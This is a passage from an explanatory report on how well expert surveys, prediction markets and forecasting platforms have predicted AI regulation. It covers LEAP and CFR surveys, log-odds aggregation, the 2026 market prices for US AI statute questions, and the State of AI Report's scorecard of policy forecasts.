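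Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum raised the problem in November 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the point and rewrote the result to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It made the same change to its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The release forecast doesn't have this problem, because respondents were predicting what a government would do rather than how the panel would vote.

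*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, selection bias and anchoring (the pull of a number the respondent has just seen) as other problems with expert surveys in general. When the institute asked members of the public in 2023 for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 percent. When it asked for odds, and gave the odds of rare events such as lightning strikes as examples, the median was 1 in 15 million. LEAP's background data could also anchor answers. Respondents who forecast AI-assisted work hours saw a current figure of 2 percent, which a later version of the source paper roughly doubled.

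### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts between 30 April and 16 June 2026. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report 362 responses, of which 237 covered every section. Respondents used a slider to rate how coherent they expected AI governance to be in 2035, from each major country running its own competing framework to all of them following common, enforced rules (a score of 100). The mean score was 32 and the median 29, and more than 80 percent of respondents chose a score below 50.

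Nobody has defined what a world with a score of 32 looks like, so nobody can score the forecast in 2035, and two people who expect the same events could choose 20 and 40. The score is also not a probability. The result does show that few of these experts expect common global rules, but it gives no information about how strict any one government will be. For example, if Washington, Brussels and Beijing all licensed frontier models under incompatible laws, governance would be very strict, but its coherence score would be close to zero.

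CFR's survey asked experts how each of several events would affect governance if it happened. More than 70 percent thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and a similar share said the same of a binding international treaty. CFR's own summary, Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, overstates the accident result by saying that more than 70 percent of respondents call an accident the most likely trigger for change. The survey responses are opinions about effects, so they don't show how likely an accident is or whether governments will act without one.

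The sample consists of the council's members and their counterparts at foreign institutes, and 84 percent of those who gave a location live in North America. Only 39 percent rated their familiarity with AI's technical side at four or five out of five, compared with 73 percent for international relations. In one headline result, 54 percent expected the ability to build frontier models to spread to dozens of actors by 2035, but that majority came from respondents aged 65 and over. Only 32 percent of them expected the ability to stay concentrated, compared with about 57 percent of those aged 35 to 64.

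### The Policy Delphi on European AI governance

In a Delphi study, experts answer questionnaires anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, the organisers show them how the group answered, and they can revise their views. The usual aim is a consensus, which may be a forecast. A *Policy Delphi* is a variant for questions without a single correct answer. Its organisers want to bring out disagreements about what governments should do, so the panel doesn't need to agree.

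Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, describe a Policy Delphi on European AI governance from 2024. They invited 203 experts, of whom 22 answered the first round and 19 the second. Of the 29 people who took part, only 12 answered both rounds. Most were academics, think-tank staff or EU policymakers, with very few from industry. The panel rated statements from 1 to 5 for how likely and how desirable they were:

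| Statement | Unlikely or very unlikely | Desirable or very desirable |
|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years | 0% | 0% |
| Treaties or international bodies will provide robust global AI governance by the end of the decade | 37% | 86% |
| Safety concerns will lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models in the next few years | 46% | 48% |

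Ojanen and colleagues conclude that the measures experts most wanted were among those they thought least likely. Global governance fits this description, and so do citizens' panels and similar ways for the public to take part. Severe restrictions on large models fit it less well, because the panel thought them less likely than global governance but also wanted them much less. The clearer, though less surprising, pattern is that experts rated good outcomes as more desirable than likely.

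The restriction item can't be scored as a probability forecast, because a rating of "unlikely" could mean 5 percent or 40 percent. It also doesn't define "severe" or "the next few years". In their 2025 article, Ojanen and colleagues wrote that the lack of concrete restrictions on large models had since confirmed the panel's view. The Anthropic directive of June 2026 contradicts that view only if an 18-day shutdown counts as "severe" and a statement in a study of European governance also covers American acts.

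The study is more useful for what it suggests about obstacles. When asked what would keep EU regulation up to date, 84 percent of the panel rated enough resources for the AI Office and national authorities as important, a higher share than for any other factor. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Someone forecasting whether the Commission will restrict a model under Article 93 should therefore look at the office's staff and budget as well as its legal powers.

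### Combining forecasts

Suppose that three forecasters give a 10, 20 and 40 percent chance that a government will restrict a model. The median is 20 percent and the ordinary mean is 23.3 percent. Another method averages the *log-odds*:

Log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The three log-odds are −2.20, −1.39 and −0.41. Their mean is −1.33, which converts back to 20.9 percent. *Extremising* then multiplies the mean log-odds by a number greater than 1, which moves the result further from 50 percent. With an illustrative factor of 1.5, the mean becomes −1.99, or 12 percent.

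The choice of method matters more when one forecaster is very confident, as a change in the lowest forecast from 10 to 0.1 percent shows:

| Method | 10%, 20%, 40% | 0.1%, 20%, 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Mean | 23.3% | 20.0% |
| Mean of log-odds | 20.9% | 5.2% |
| Mean of log-odds, extremised by 1.5 | 12.0% | 1.3% |

The log-odds methods give a lot of influence to someone who claims near-certainty. This helps if the person knows something the others don't, such as that officials have already dropped the plan, but does harm if they are just overconfident.

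Extremising, or pushing a combined forecast away from 50 percent, is useful because each forecaster may hold a different piece of the evidence. If several people independently reach 70 percent for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons would be more confident than any of them. But extremising can be a mistake when the event is rare. Suppose three forecasters all start from a base rate of 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. The first learns nothing new. The second finds evidence that multiplies the odds by 2.25, giving 20 percent, and the third finds separate evidence that multiplies them by 6, giving 40 percent. Someone with all the evidence would multiply the odds by 13.5 and arrive at 60 percent. Extremising instead lowers the combined forecast to 12 percent, because it moves the forecast away from 50 percent rather than away from the 10 percent base rate.

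Forecasters of AI policy rarely have separate evidence. Most read the same White House leaks and news reports, so there is little reason to extremise their combined forecast. The median is a sensible default, and Murphy and colleagues note that it performs well in many settings. Extremising would not change LEAP's forecast of 50 percent by 2030, because the log-odds of 50 percent are zero.

### How far expertise helps

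Philip Tetlock, a psychologist and one of LEAP's designers, has studied this since the 1980s. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock was struck by how fundamentally eminent analysts disagreed about the cold war, and wondered what the word "expert" meant. He then collected more than 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. Most questions had three possible outcomes: no change, an increase or a decrease.

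In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that the experts did little better on average than someone who gave each outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists were no more accurate in their own fields than well-informed people from other fields. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

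From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran forecasting tournaments with about 500 questions on world events. Teams based at universities competed to produce the most accurate combined forecasts. Philip Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers, gave some of them short training in probability, and put some into groups. When it combined their forecasts, it gave more weight to people with good records and then moved the result closer to 0 or 100 percent. According to *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, the project beat the official control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second. The top 2 percent of its forecasters became the original superforecasters, and they stayed accurate in later years, so their success wasn't just luck.

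Some of this should carry over to AI policy, since tracking accuracy, starting from base rates and combining many forecasts don't depend on the subject. Being a well-known commentator on AI law is not a reason to trust someone's probability estimates if they have no record of accurate forecasts.

The superforecasters' advantage is less certain to carry over. Most tournament questions resolved within a year, so participants could learn from their mistakes, but LEAP's release question may not resolve until 2034. The tournaments also covered events that often had a long history, while the US government first restricted a frontier model in June 2026.

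Specialists may have an advantage on some long-range questions. *Long range subjective probability*, an analysis of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead, found that specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster over time on the topics where expertise didn't help. Controls on frontier models resemble nuclear proliferation because in both, a few actors face technical and legal limits that a specialist can learn. But the comparison is loose, and a letter from a commerce secretary can depend more on personalities than on specialist knowledge.

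Experts have forecast AI progress itself better than superforecasters have. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also reports that results on AI benchmarks had outpaced most LEAP panellists' near-term expectations. In 2025, LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 75 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. According to Todd, models had reached 94 percent by September 2026.

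If governments restrict models because the models have become dangerous, a panel that expects capabilities too late will also tend to expect restrictions too late. LEAP's release forecast may therefore be too low for the next few years. But superforecasters generally expected slightly less AI progress than the experts and still gave the same 50 percent by 2030. Their views on the speed of progress may have had little effect on their forecast of government action. If so, correcting those views wouldn't change the forecast dates much.

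## Prediction markets and open forecasting platforms

LEAP's panellists forecast release restrictions before the Anthropic directive and could not revise their answers afterwards. Prediction markets and open forecasting platforms keep a question open until the event happens or the deadline passes, and anyone can join and update their forecasts the same day news breaks. In 2026 several asked whether the US would adopt a binding AI safety rule that year, and their probabilities ranged from 9 to 37 percent.

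### How a price becomes a probability

On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. One contract on the US exchange Kalshi, with terms set out in *AILEGISLATION*, pays $1 if a law restricting AI in one of several listed ways is passed by the deadline, and nothing otherwise. Its price moves in one-cent steps, and the position limit is $25,000 per member.

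Suppose a Yes contract costs 20 cents and pays $1 if a law passes. A trader who thinks the law has a 30 percent chance expects an average payout of 30 cents, for a gain of 10 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 10 percent can buy No for 80 cents and expect an average payout of 90. Buying Yes raises its price and buying No lowers it, until the two sides balance. People read the resulting price as a probability, so 20 cents means 20 percent. The price gives the most weight to the traders who bet the most, who may be well informed or may only have more money.

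A prediction market contract often has no single price. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* displayed a 7 percent chance of a valuation between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion, but Yes cost 11.1 cents and No cost 96.8. Buying No at 96.8 cents amounts to selling Yes at 3.2, so the 7 percent was only the midpoint of a wide *spread*, the gap between the buying and selling prices. For Kalshi's contract on an AI law, the analysis site Octagon AI listed Yes at 32 cents, No at 73 and the last trade at 26, so a journalist could have quoted anything from 26 to 32 percent.

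### Unpaid forecasts and play money

Nobody trades on Metaculus. Each user enters a probability, and the site combines them into a "community prediction", normally a median of everyone's latest forecast that gives recent ones more weight. If n numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest, the usual formula is:

Weight of forecast n ∝ e^√n

On a Metaculus question with 820 forecasters, the newest 40 or so carry half the weight. On some questions, including the August 2025 one about Metaculus's own forecast, the platform instead weights everyone equally and includes bots.

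The way forecasts are weighted matters when people rarely return to a question. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* stood at 21 percent on 26 July 2026, with 820 forecasters. The question came from a contest that Metaculus ran with the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* explains that the $10,000 in prizes depended only on forecasts standing on 17 January. Anyone who updated after the June order could gain only a place on the site's leaderboards. The July figure could therefore consist largely of January opinions if forecasts are weighted equally, and it mostly reflects a few dozen people under the usual weights. Either way, it does not represent 820 people's assessment of the summer's events.

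Manifold uses play money called mana (Ṁ), which users can't cash out. They trade against an automated pool of Yes and No shares, so there is always a price, even if nobody else wants to trade. In the simplest version, the number of Yes shares (Y) times the number of No shares (N) stays constant, and:

Probability = N / (Y + N)

When someone bets on No, the program adds the stake to both sides of the pool, then gives the bettor No shares until the product of the two share counts returns to its old value. A pool of 100 Yes and 100 No shares puts the probability of Yes at 50 percent. After a bet of Ṁ31 on No, the pool holds 131 Yes shares and 76.3 No shares, and the probability falls to 37 percent.

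In January, Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question showed 37 percent on a pool of Ṁ100, after three people had traded a total of Ṁ31. The figure may have been only the default of 50 percent, moved by a few small bets.

### The 2026 questions

The four main questions all had deadlines at the end of 2026, but they accept different events:

| Question | What has to happen | Can an executive order count? |
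|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, and Manifold's copy | A law or order puts a new safety requirement on a private AI company because of its model's general capabilities | Yes |
| Polymarket | A law bans particular AI systems, limits their training or uses, or requires human oversight | No |
| Kalshi | A law bans language-model products, limits their training or uses, or restricts their trade with foreigners | No |
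| Manifold, on "Mythos-class" models | A law or final agency rule sets mandatory requirements for models with Mythos-like abilities | No |

Some of the 2026 prices come from the platforms themselves and others from sites that copy them. The tracking site ClearMarket recorded both statute markets on 3 June, the day after Trump signed the order on voluntary review. Its entry for the Polymarket market is *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*, and its entry for the Kalshi market is *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*

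| Date in 2026 | Question | Probability | Total traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Manifold's copy | 37% | Ṁ31 |
| 15 March | Kalshi | 32% | not given |
| 9 May | Manifold's copy | 26% | Ṁ6,900 |
| 14 May | Polymarket | 28% | $98,173 |
| 18 May | Polymarket | 23% | not given |
| 3 June | Polymarket | 9% | $99,437 |
| 3 June | Kalshi | 17% | $7,123 |
| 17 June | Manifold, Mythos-class | 35% | Ṁ3,800 |
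| 26 July | Metaculus | 21% | no trading |

The March price is from Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, and the mid-May prices are from Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* and Orrery's *The market moved*.

In early May the White House was considering a much stricter order than the one Trump signed. On Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, a trading bot's operator had it explain its bets in the comments. News on 6 May that officials were studying compulsory vetting had lifted the price by about 12 points, to 31 percent, and the bot raised its estimate from 12 to 45 percent. The bot was right that an order making vetting compulsory would have counted, but it was wrong to cite progress on the GUARD Act, a Senate bill on chatbot disclosures and age checks, because the market's criteria exclude requirements based on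 a particular application or audience.

According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House then postponed a signing planned for 21 May because of worries about American competitiveness. The 2 June order made the review voluntary. Metaculus lists a "watered down" order as one factor lowering its forecast and the government's request that OpenAI stagger a release as one raising it.

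All of these figures predate the order and accord of 29 September. Neither meets any of the four sets of criteria, because the order changed what agencies call AI and the accord is voluntary. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Two weeks earlier, Everett and Gold (2026) had judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to legislate before the midterms was essentially gone. The Anthropic directive, the one binding federal restriction on a frontier model in 2026, doesn't count under any question in the table either, because it was a letter from a department.

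The July figure of 21 percent is far too high to quote in December. If a qualifying act had been equally likely every day, a 21 percent chance with 158 days left would have fallen to under 4 percent by 6 December, with 25 days left. The September events are a reason for an even lower estimate, though a year-end defence bill could still include a qualifying provision.

### What counts, and how little money moved the price

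Polymarket's 9 percent for a statute and Metaculus' 21 percent for a statute or order are seven weeks apart and cover events that only partly overlap, so the 12-point difference is not the probability of an order. For example, a law that barred chatbots from certain uses could count on Polymarket but not on Metaculus, which counts only requirements based on a model's general capabilities.

The Kalshi and Polymarket questions both required a statute, yet on 3 June their prices were eight points apart. A trader could have tried to exploit this by buying Yes on Polymarket for 9 cents and No on Kalshi for 83, or 92 cents together. The pair pays $1 if both questions resolve the same way, for a gain of 8 cents. But Kalshi also counts laws that restrict the sale of American language models abroad. If Congress passed only a law of that kind, both contracts would lose and the trader would lose the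 whole 92 cents. A spread like the one Octagon AI listed would also have taken much of the gain. So the prices could stay apart even if every trader was sensible.

Thin trading is probably a bigger reason not to read much into these prices. Polymarket's price fell from 28 to 9 percent between 14 May and 3 June while its total volume rose by only $1,264. The shorter time left accounts for about two of those 19 points. Orrery recorded a fall of seven points within a day on $151.51 of trading and suggested that traders "may be reading new information", but one person trading on a hunch could have caused the same fall. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* shows the market in May with $1,900 of liquidity, roughly the money available to trade against, and no trades in 24 hours. Kalshi's version had only $31 of trading in the day before ClearMarket's snapshot.

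The oddest figure is the 35 percent on Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?*. A YES resolution required a binding statute or a finished agency rule in just over six months, and the criteria explicitly excluded the Anthropic directive. A bot estimated the chance at 15 to 18 percent, commenting that a final rule by December would need a published draft by about mid-June and that it had found none. But the bot bet only Ṁ130, and moving the price down to its estimate would have taken thousands. The market was a day old and had seven traders, so its price deserves almost no weight.

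### Why a contract worth 3 percent can trade at 6

Even traders who know that a price is too high may have no reason to correct it. Suppose a law has a 3 percent chance, but Yes trades at 6 cents with 211 days to go, as was the case for Polymarket's deadline on 3 June. The way to profit is to buy No at 94 cents, which pays 97 cents on average. The trader also faces some costs:

| Item | Cents per contract |
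|---|---|
| Average payout | 97.0 |
| Quoted price of No | −94.0 |
| Spread (the trader pays 95, not 94) | −1.0 |
| Fee | −0.6 |
| Interest lost over 211 days at 4% a year | −2.2 |
| Average result | −0.8 |

The spread and interest rate are assumptions. The fee follows the trade-tracking site Struct, whose figures for two Polymarket questions on AI policy work out at 0.6 and 0.9 percent of the money traded. The trader is right about the law and still loses 0.8 cents on average, so the price stays at 6. (Somebody also has to want Yes at that price, such as an optimist or a company insuring itself against the law.)

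The effect of the locked-up money alone is:

Highest stable price = 1 − (1 − p) / (1 + r × T)

Here p is the true probability, r is the yearly return the trader could get elsewhere and T is the time left in years. For a 3 percent event 211 days away, the formula gives 5.2 percent if r is 4 percent and 8.3 percent if r is 10 percent. Even an impossible event could trade at about 2 cents. The bias mostly affects unlikely events, because betting against them ties up nearly a dollar to win a few cents. It shrinks as the deadline approaches, and it disappears if the platform pays enough interest on open positions.

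On 1 December 2025, with 30 days left, Quiver Quantitative reported that Kalshi's contract on an AI law before 2026 stood at 6 percent. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's unpaid forecasters put a similar question at 1 percent that week. Betting against the law on Kalshi meant tying up 94 cents per contract for a month, but the lost interest was about 0.3 cents, too little to explain the gap. The two questions had slightly different criteria, but the small potential profit may matter more. About 26,600 contracts were outstanding, so someone holding the No side of all of them at 94 cents would have made at most $1,600, too little to interest a professional trader.

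### Inside knowledge and disputed outcomes

Officials know about government decisions before the public does. Struct recorded $169,000 of trading by 668 accounts on whether Trump would order a federal review of AI model releases by 31 May. Anyone in the White House who knew that the 21 May signing would not go ahead could have bought No before the news came out. By mid-June, people had also traded $370,000 on whether Fable 5 would return for US customers by 1 July, a decision that depended largely on Lutnick. There is no public evidence that officials traded on either question, but both offered an insider far more potential profit than the thinly traded markets on a statute.

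The best-known suspicious trade was a bet on Nicolás Maduro's removal. A Polymarket trader placed it before US forces captured him in January 2026 and made more than $400,000, according to Grigera Naón (2026) in *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat*. The article doesn't identify the trader as an official, and outsiders can't tell from the timing alone whether the trader had inside information or made a lucky guess.

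*Kalshi and Polymarket rush to update their policies* (Sweet, 2026) reports that both companies tightened their rules after two senators announced a bill in March that threatened their business. Kalshi barred candidates from trading on their own campaigns, and Polymarket barred trading on confidential information. Such rules are hard to enforce when users can trade without publicly revealing their identities. In November, Kalshi paused its contracts on what Trump would say in public after they raised worries about insider trading.

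An insider's bet can make the price more accurate, at the expense of whoever takes the other side. But to a forecaster it looks like any other bet, including one meant to mislead. K&L Gates' *2026 Mid Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) warns that large traders can use their positions to create a narrative about the outcome. In a market where $1,264 of trading accompanied a 19-point fall, a lobbying group could move the price and get a headline for less than the cost of a newspaper advertisement.

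Traders can also predict an event correctly and still lose money because of how the contract is worded. Grigera Naón reports that when Iran's supreme leader Ali Khamenei was killed, Kalshi declined to pay people who had bet that he would leave office, because its rules excluded death. Kalshi's staff decide such cases. Polymarket uses an outside system called UMA, in which an approved user proposes an outcome and holders of UMA's digital tokens vote if somebody disputes it.

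Polymarket had a second version of its review question, with a deadline of 30 June. To resolve Yes, it required an executive action creating a federal process for reviewing the public release of new models, and it excluded "non-binding statements". Trump's order, signed on 2 June, told agencies to set up a review but let developers decline it. The next day, Struct showed Yes trading at 25 cents. Traders already knew what the order contained, so unless they expected another one within four weeks, the price reflected how likely they thought it was that this one would count. On a literal reading, Yes had a decent case, because the market's rules did not require the review to be mandatory for developers.

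On 19 November the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which would ban contracts tied to war, terrorism or a person's death on federally supervised exchanges. The House had not yet voted on it. The Act would not affect contracts on AI statutes, but it would probably rule out a market on whether an AI disaster kills at least 50 people, leaving that question to surveys and unpaid platforms.

### Markets and unpaid platforms compared

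The best direct comparison of prediction markets and polls comes from the same IARPA tournaments that produced the superforecasters. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to a prediction market or to a "prediction poll", in which they stated probabilities and received Brier scores. The 261 questions were about world politics. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. But polls of people in teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then adjusted the result for calibration.

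Those markets ranked traders by their earnings and did not use the traders' own money, so the study doesn't show how a busy real-money exchange would have done. *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (2004), by Emile Servan-Schreiber and colleagues, found a play-money and a real-money market about equally accurate on 208 American football games. Football markets attract many traders, so this result may not apply to Manifold's question on Mythos-class models, which had seven.

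Unpaid or lightly paid forecasting can do better than Metaculus' community prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reproduces Metaculus' own comparison, in which professional forecasters are well ahead of the community and the best AI models were close to its level by May 2026.

Atanasov and colleagues found that prediction polls had their biggest advantage over markets at the start of long-running questions. Most questions about AI statutes run for a year or more, and their markets are much thinner than election markets. For these questions, a recently updated forecast from people with good forecasting records is probably a better guide than a market price, at least until there is enough money in the market to make correcting the price worthwhile.

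## How scored forecasts of AI regulation have turned out

The studies that compared markets with polls used questions about world politics and football. There are far fewer scored forecasts of AI regulation, and most come from one annual report and from play-money markets on a handful of bills. Each was scored by the publisher that made it or the platform that ran the question.

### The State of AI Report's scorecard

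The State of AI Report is a yearly review from the investment firm Air Street Capital. Since 2018, each edition has ended with six to ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the following edition grades as hits, partials or misses. The report's *AI predictions for 2027* lists 69 graded forecasts from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48 percent, or 57 percent if a partial counts as half a hit.

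The predictions carry no probabilities, so they have no Brier score and nobody can check their calibration. A hit rate also depends on how daring the predictions are. The State of AI Report itself points out that someone who predicted nothing unusual would score well without telling anyone much. A rate of 48 percent is therefore neither good nor bad by itself, but it does allow a comparison between subjects. The publisher labels seven of the 69 forecasts as policy:

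| Edition | Forecast for the next twelve months | Verdict | Publisher's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | An elected UK, US or EU politician backs regulating AGI labs like biosafety labs | Miss | No backing for that approach |
| 2023 | Authorities investigate a generative AI media company over misuse in the 2024 US election | Partial | "Not yet, but there's still time" |
| 2023 | The US or UK competition authority investigates the Microsoft–OpenAI deal | Hit | Both were investigating |
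| 2023 | Global AI governance makes little progress beyond voluntary commitments | Hit | Summit commitments stayed voluntary |
| 2024 | Frontier labs change how they collect data as court cases near trial | Hit | Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors; OpenAI's content deals |
| 2024 | Early implementation of the EU AI Act is softer than expected | Partial | Phased duties and a voluntary code |
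| 2025 | Trump issues an order to ban state AI laws, and the Supreme Court finds it unconstitutional | Partial | An order but no such ruling |

The policy label doesn't reliably identify forecasts about government action. The policy-labelled forecast about data collection concerns companies, while six forecasts under other labels depend on a government or an international body. The forecast that Nvidia would fail to complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm, which regulators were investigating, was a hit. Forecasts of a US security review of a foreign state's investment in an AI lab and of an emergency NATO or UN debate after an AI-driven attack were partly correct. The other three were misses. No government in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, blocked a US or Chinese takeover of a leading machine-learning company, access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers didn't become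 an explicit part of the trade war by 2019, and "AI neutrality" didn't become a foreign-policy doctrine.

| Group | Forecasts | Hits | Partials | Misses | Hit rate | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled policy | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 43% | 64% |
| All other labels | 62 | 30 | 10 | 22 | 48% | 56% |
| Depends on a government or international body | 12 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 25% | 46% |
| Depends on anything else | 57 | 30 | 8 | 19 | 53% | 60% |

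Forecasts that the publisher labelled as policy did slightly worse or slightly better than the rest, depending on how partly correct ones are counted. When forecasts are grouped by who had to act, those about governments did clearly worse. The publisher likewise says it predicts technology and its builders better than it predicts dealmakers and governments.

Twelve forecasts picked at random from the 69 would include three or fewer hits about 8 percent of the time, so the gap could be due to chance. Anyone regrouping the forecasts now also knows how each was scored, which makes it easy to choose groups that make the results look good or bad.

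### Checking the verdicts

The publisher advises readers to treat its partial verdicts "with appropriate suspicion", because it does the grading itself. This advice matters more than it used to, because partial verdicts made up 5 of the 10 verdicts in 2026, compared with 8 of the 59 before then.

The forecast about Trump's order is the easiest to check because the publisher explained its grading criteria in July 2026. According to the State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?*, a hit required a Supreme Court ruling against the order or its main applications. Injunctions from lower courts would point to a partial grade. The forecast would be a miss if the Justice Department's lawsuits succeeded or didn't reach the Supreme Court in time.

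Trump signed the order in December 2025, two months after the prediction. He gave agencies until 11 March to carry out various tasks, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports that only the Justice Department met the deadline, by setting up its litigation task force on 9 January. A case then had about nine months to reach the Supreme Court, which would be very fast for American litigation. In October the publisher wrote that it had found no matching Supreme Court ruling and graded the forecast partial. It cited no injunctions, so under its own July rule it should have graded the forecast a miss. Counting the half about the order as correct is also somewhat generous, because the order sends federal lawyers to court but doesn't ban anything.

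A condition can easily get lost when a forecast is turned into a market question. Manifold's *SOAI#10*, a market on whether the publisher would grade the forecast as fulfilled, stood at 82 percent in April 2026. Its title refers only to "an unconstitutional executive order" and leaves out the Supreme Court condition. A bot that bought Yes at 81 percent argued that the order was plainly aimed at state AI laws and called its constitutionality "debatable", but under the scorecard's wording the grade depended on constitutionality. The market's rules also allow only Yes or No, so they don't cover a partial grade.

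Two other forecasts given partial credit look like misses. No investigation had turned up twelve months after the election forecast, and its time was up, so "there's still time" doesn't justify half a point. On the foreign investment forecast, the publisher itself wrote that the Gulf projects it had found were infrastructure partnerships, not investments in labs, so there was no relevant investment for a security review to examine.

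The EU AI Act prediction deserved its partial grade, but the publisher gave a weak reason for it, citing the phasing-in of obligations, which had always been part of the Act. Better evidence came a few weeks after the grading, when the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. The predictions graded correct also deserved their grades. According to the State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*, the UK authority began examining in December 2023 whether the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership amounted to a merger, and its US counterpart demanded information about the investment.

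If the three doubtful partials are counted as misses, the twelve forecasts about governments yield three hits, two partials and seven misses. Their score with half credit for partials falls from 46 to 33 percent. The strict hit rate stays at 25 percent, which is a good reason to prefer it.

A different problem is that the publisher's schedule can require it to score a forecast before the outcome is known. Its 2025 edition predicted that opposition to data centres would sway some of the 2026 midterm elections, but its 2026 edition came out in October, before anyone had voted. The publisher scored the forecast as partial because the effect on the results was still unknown. Commentators have since disagreed about that effect, but the forecast could not have been scored as a hit before the vote.

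### The Metaculus series

Metaculus' *Regulation of AI* (2023) is a series of 70 questions, mostly about what the US government could do in the near term to reduce risks from AI. Unlike the predictions in the State of AI Report, these questions have probabilities and written resolution criteria.

*Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) opened on Metaculus in October 2023. Metaculus resolved the question as Yes on 12 July 2024, the day the Act appeared in the EU's official journal. The final forecast from 92 people was 99 percent, which gives a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001.

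That score is weak evidence of foresight, because EU negotiators had agreed in December 2023 that the Act would cover general-purpose models, and forecasters had seven months to read about it. A forecast from November 2023 would be more useful, because France, Germany and Italy were then pushing to leave foundation models to self-regulation. Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a question about a frontier safety bill, has the same problem. It resolved as No with a final forecast of 1 percent from 118 people, but it stayed open until the day after the governor's veto.

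These two questions were included because each has a recorded forecast and a recorded resolution, so they are not a random sample. Other Metaculus forecasts look good but don't qualify because they have no recorded resolution, and a reader's guess can't replace one. For example, users gave a 10 percent chance in Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023), and neither government had introduced such licences by the deadline at the end of 2025. One question out of 70 can't show how the series as a whole did, and the questions with the clearest outcomes may also have been the easiest to forecast.

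### Odds before four decisions

Dated copies of Manifold's markets record what people believed while the outcome was still open, which the final Metaculus figures do not. They cover California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, and two state laws from 2025. The fourth decision, on the federal moratorium, has no usable price.

California's SB 1047 would have required the largest AI developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In the summer of 2024, forecasters put the chance that Governor Gavin Newsom would veto it at about 50 percent. *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, an online discussion from that time, compared this with a base rate of about 15 percent for bills that reached his desk. Participants attributed the difference to Newsom's presidential ambitions and to Nancy Pelosi's opposition. One of them believed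 she had never before spoken out against a state bill by a California Democrat.

By 20 September, nine days before Newsom vetoed the bill, Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* had moved to 77 percent for a veto, 17 percent for a signature and 6 percent for the bill becoming law without one. Manifold's main market on the bill gave it a 26 percent chance of becoming law. A forecaster who relied only on how often governors veto bills, ignoring what was known about Newsom and SB 1047, would have said 85 percent and received a Brier score of 0.72, against 0.07 for the main market.

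The prices weren't fully consistent, though. Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will California Senate Bill 1047*, which required Newsom's signature, stood at 23 percent on the same day that the other market priced a signature at 17 percent. Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill?* records $554,000 of real-money trading by 519 accounts on Polymarket. The last trades there, at a tenth of a cent for Yes, can't count as forecasts because the result was practically settled by then.

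The figures on record for the moratorium on state AI laws also come too late to show what people expected before the Senate voted on 1 July. Good Judgment Open's crowd stood at 3 percent, unchanged over the previous month, on a question that opened on 6 June 2025, so this figure must date from after the vote. Earlier expectations are recorded only in words. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that many insiders, including Vice President JD Vance, expected the Byrd rule, which keeps non-budget measures out of budget bills, to block the moratorium. Then the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it complied. Zvi (2025) recalls in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that it looked for a while as if the moratorium might pass.

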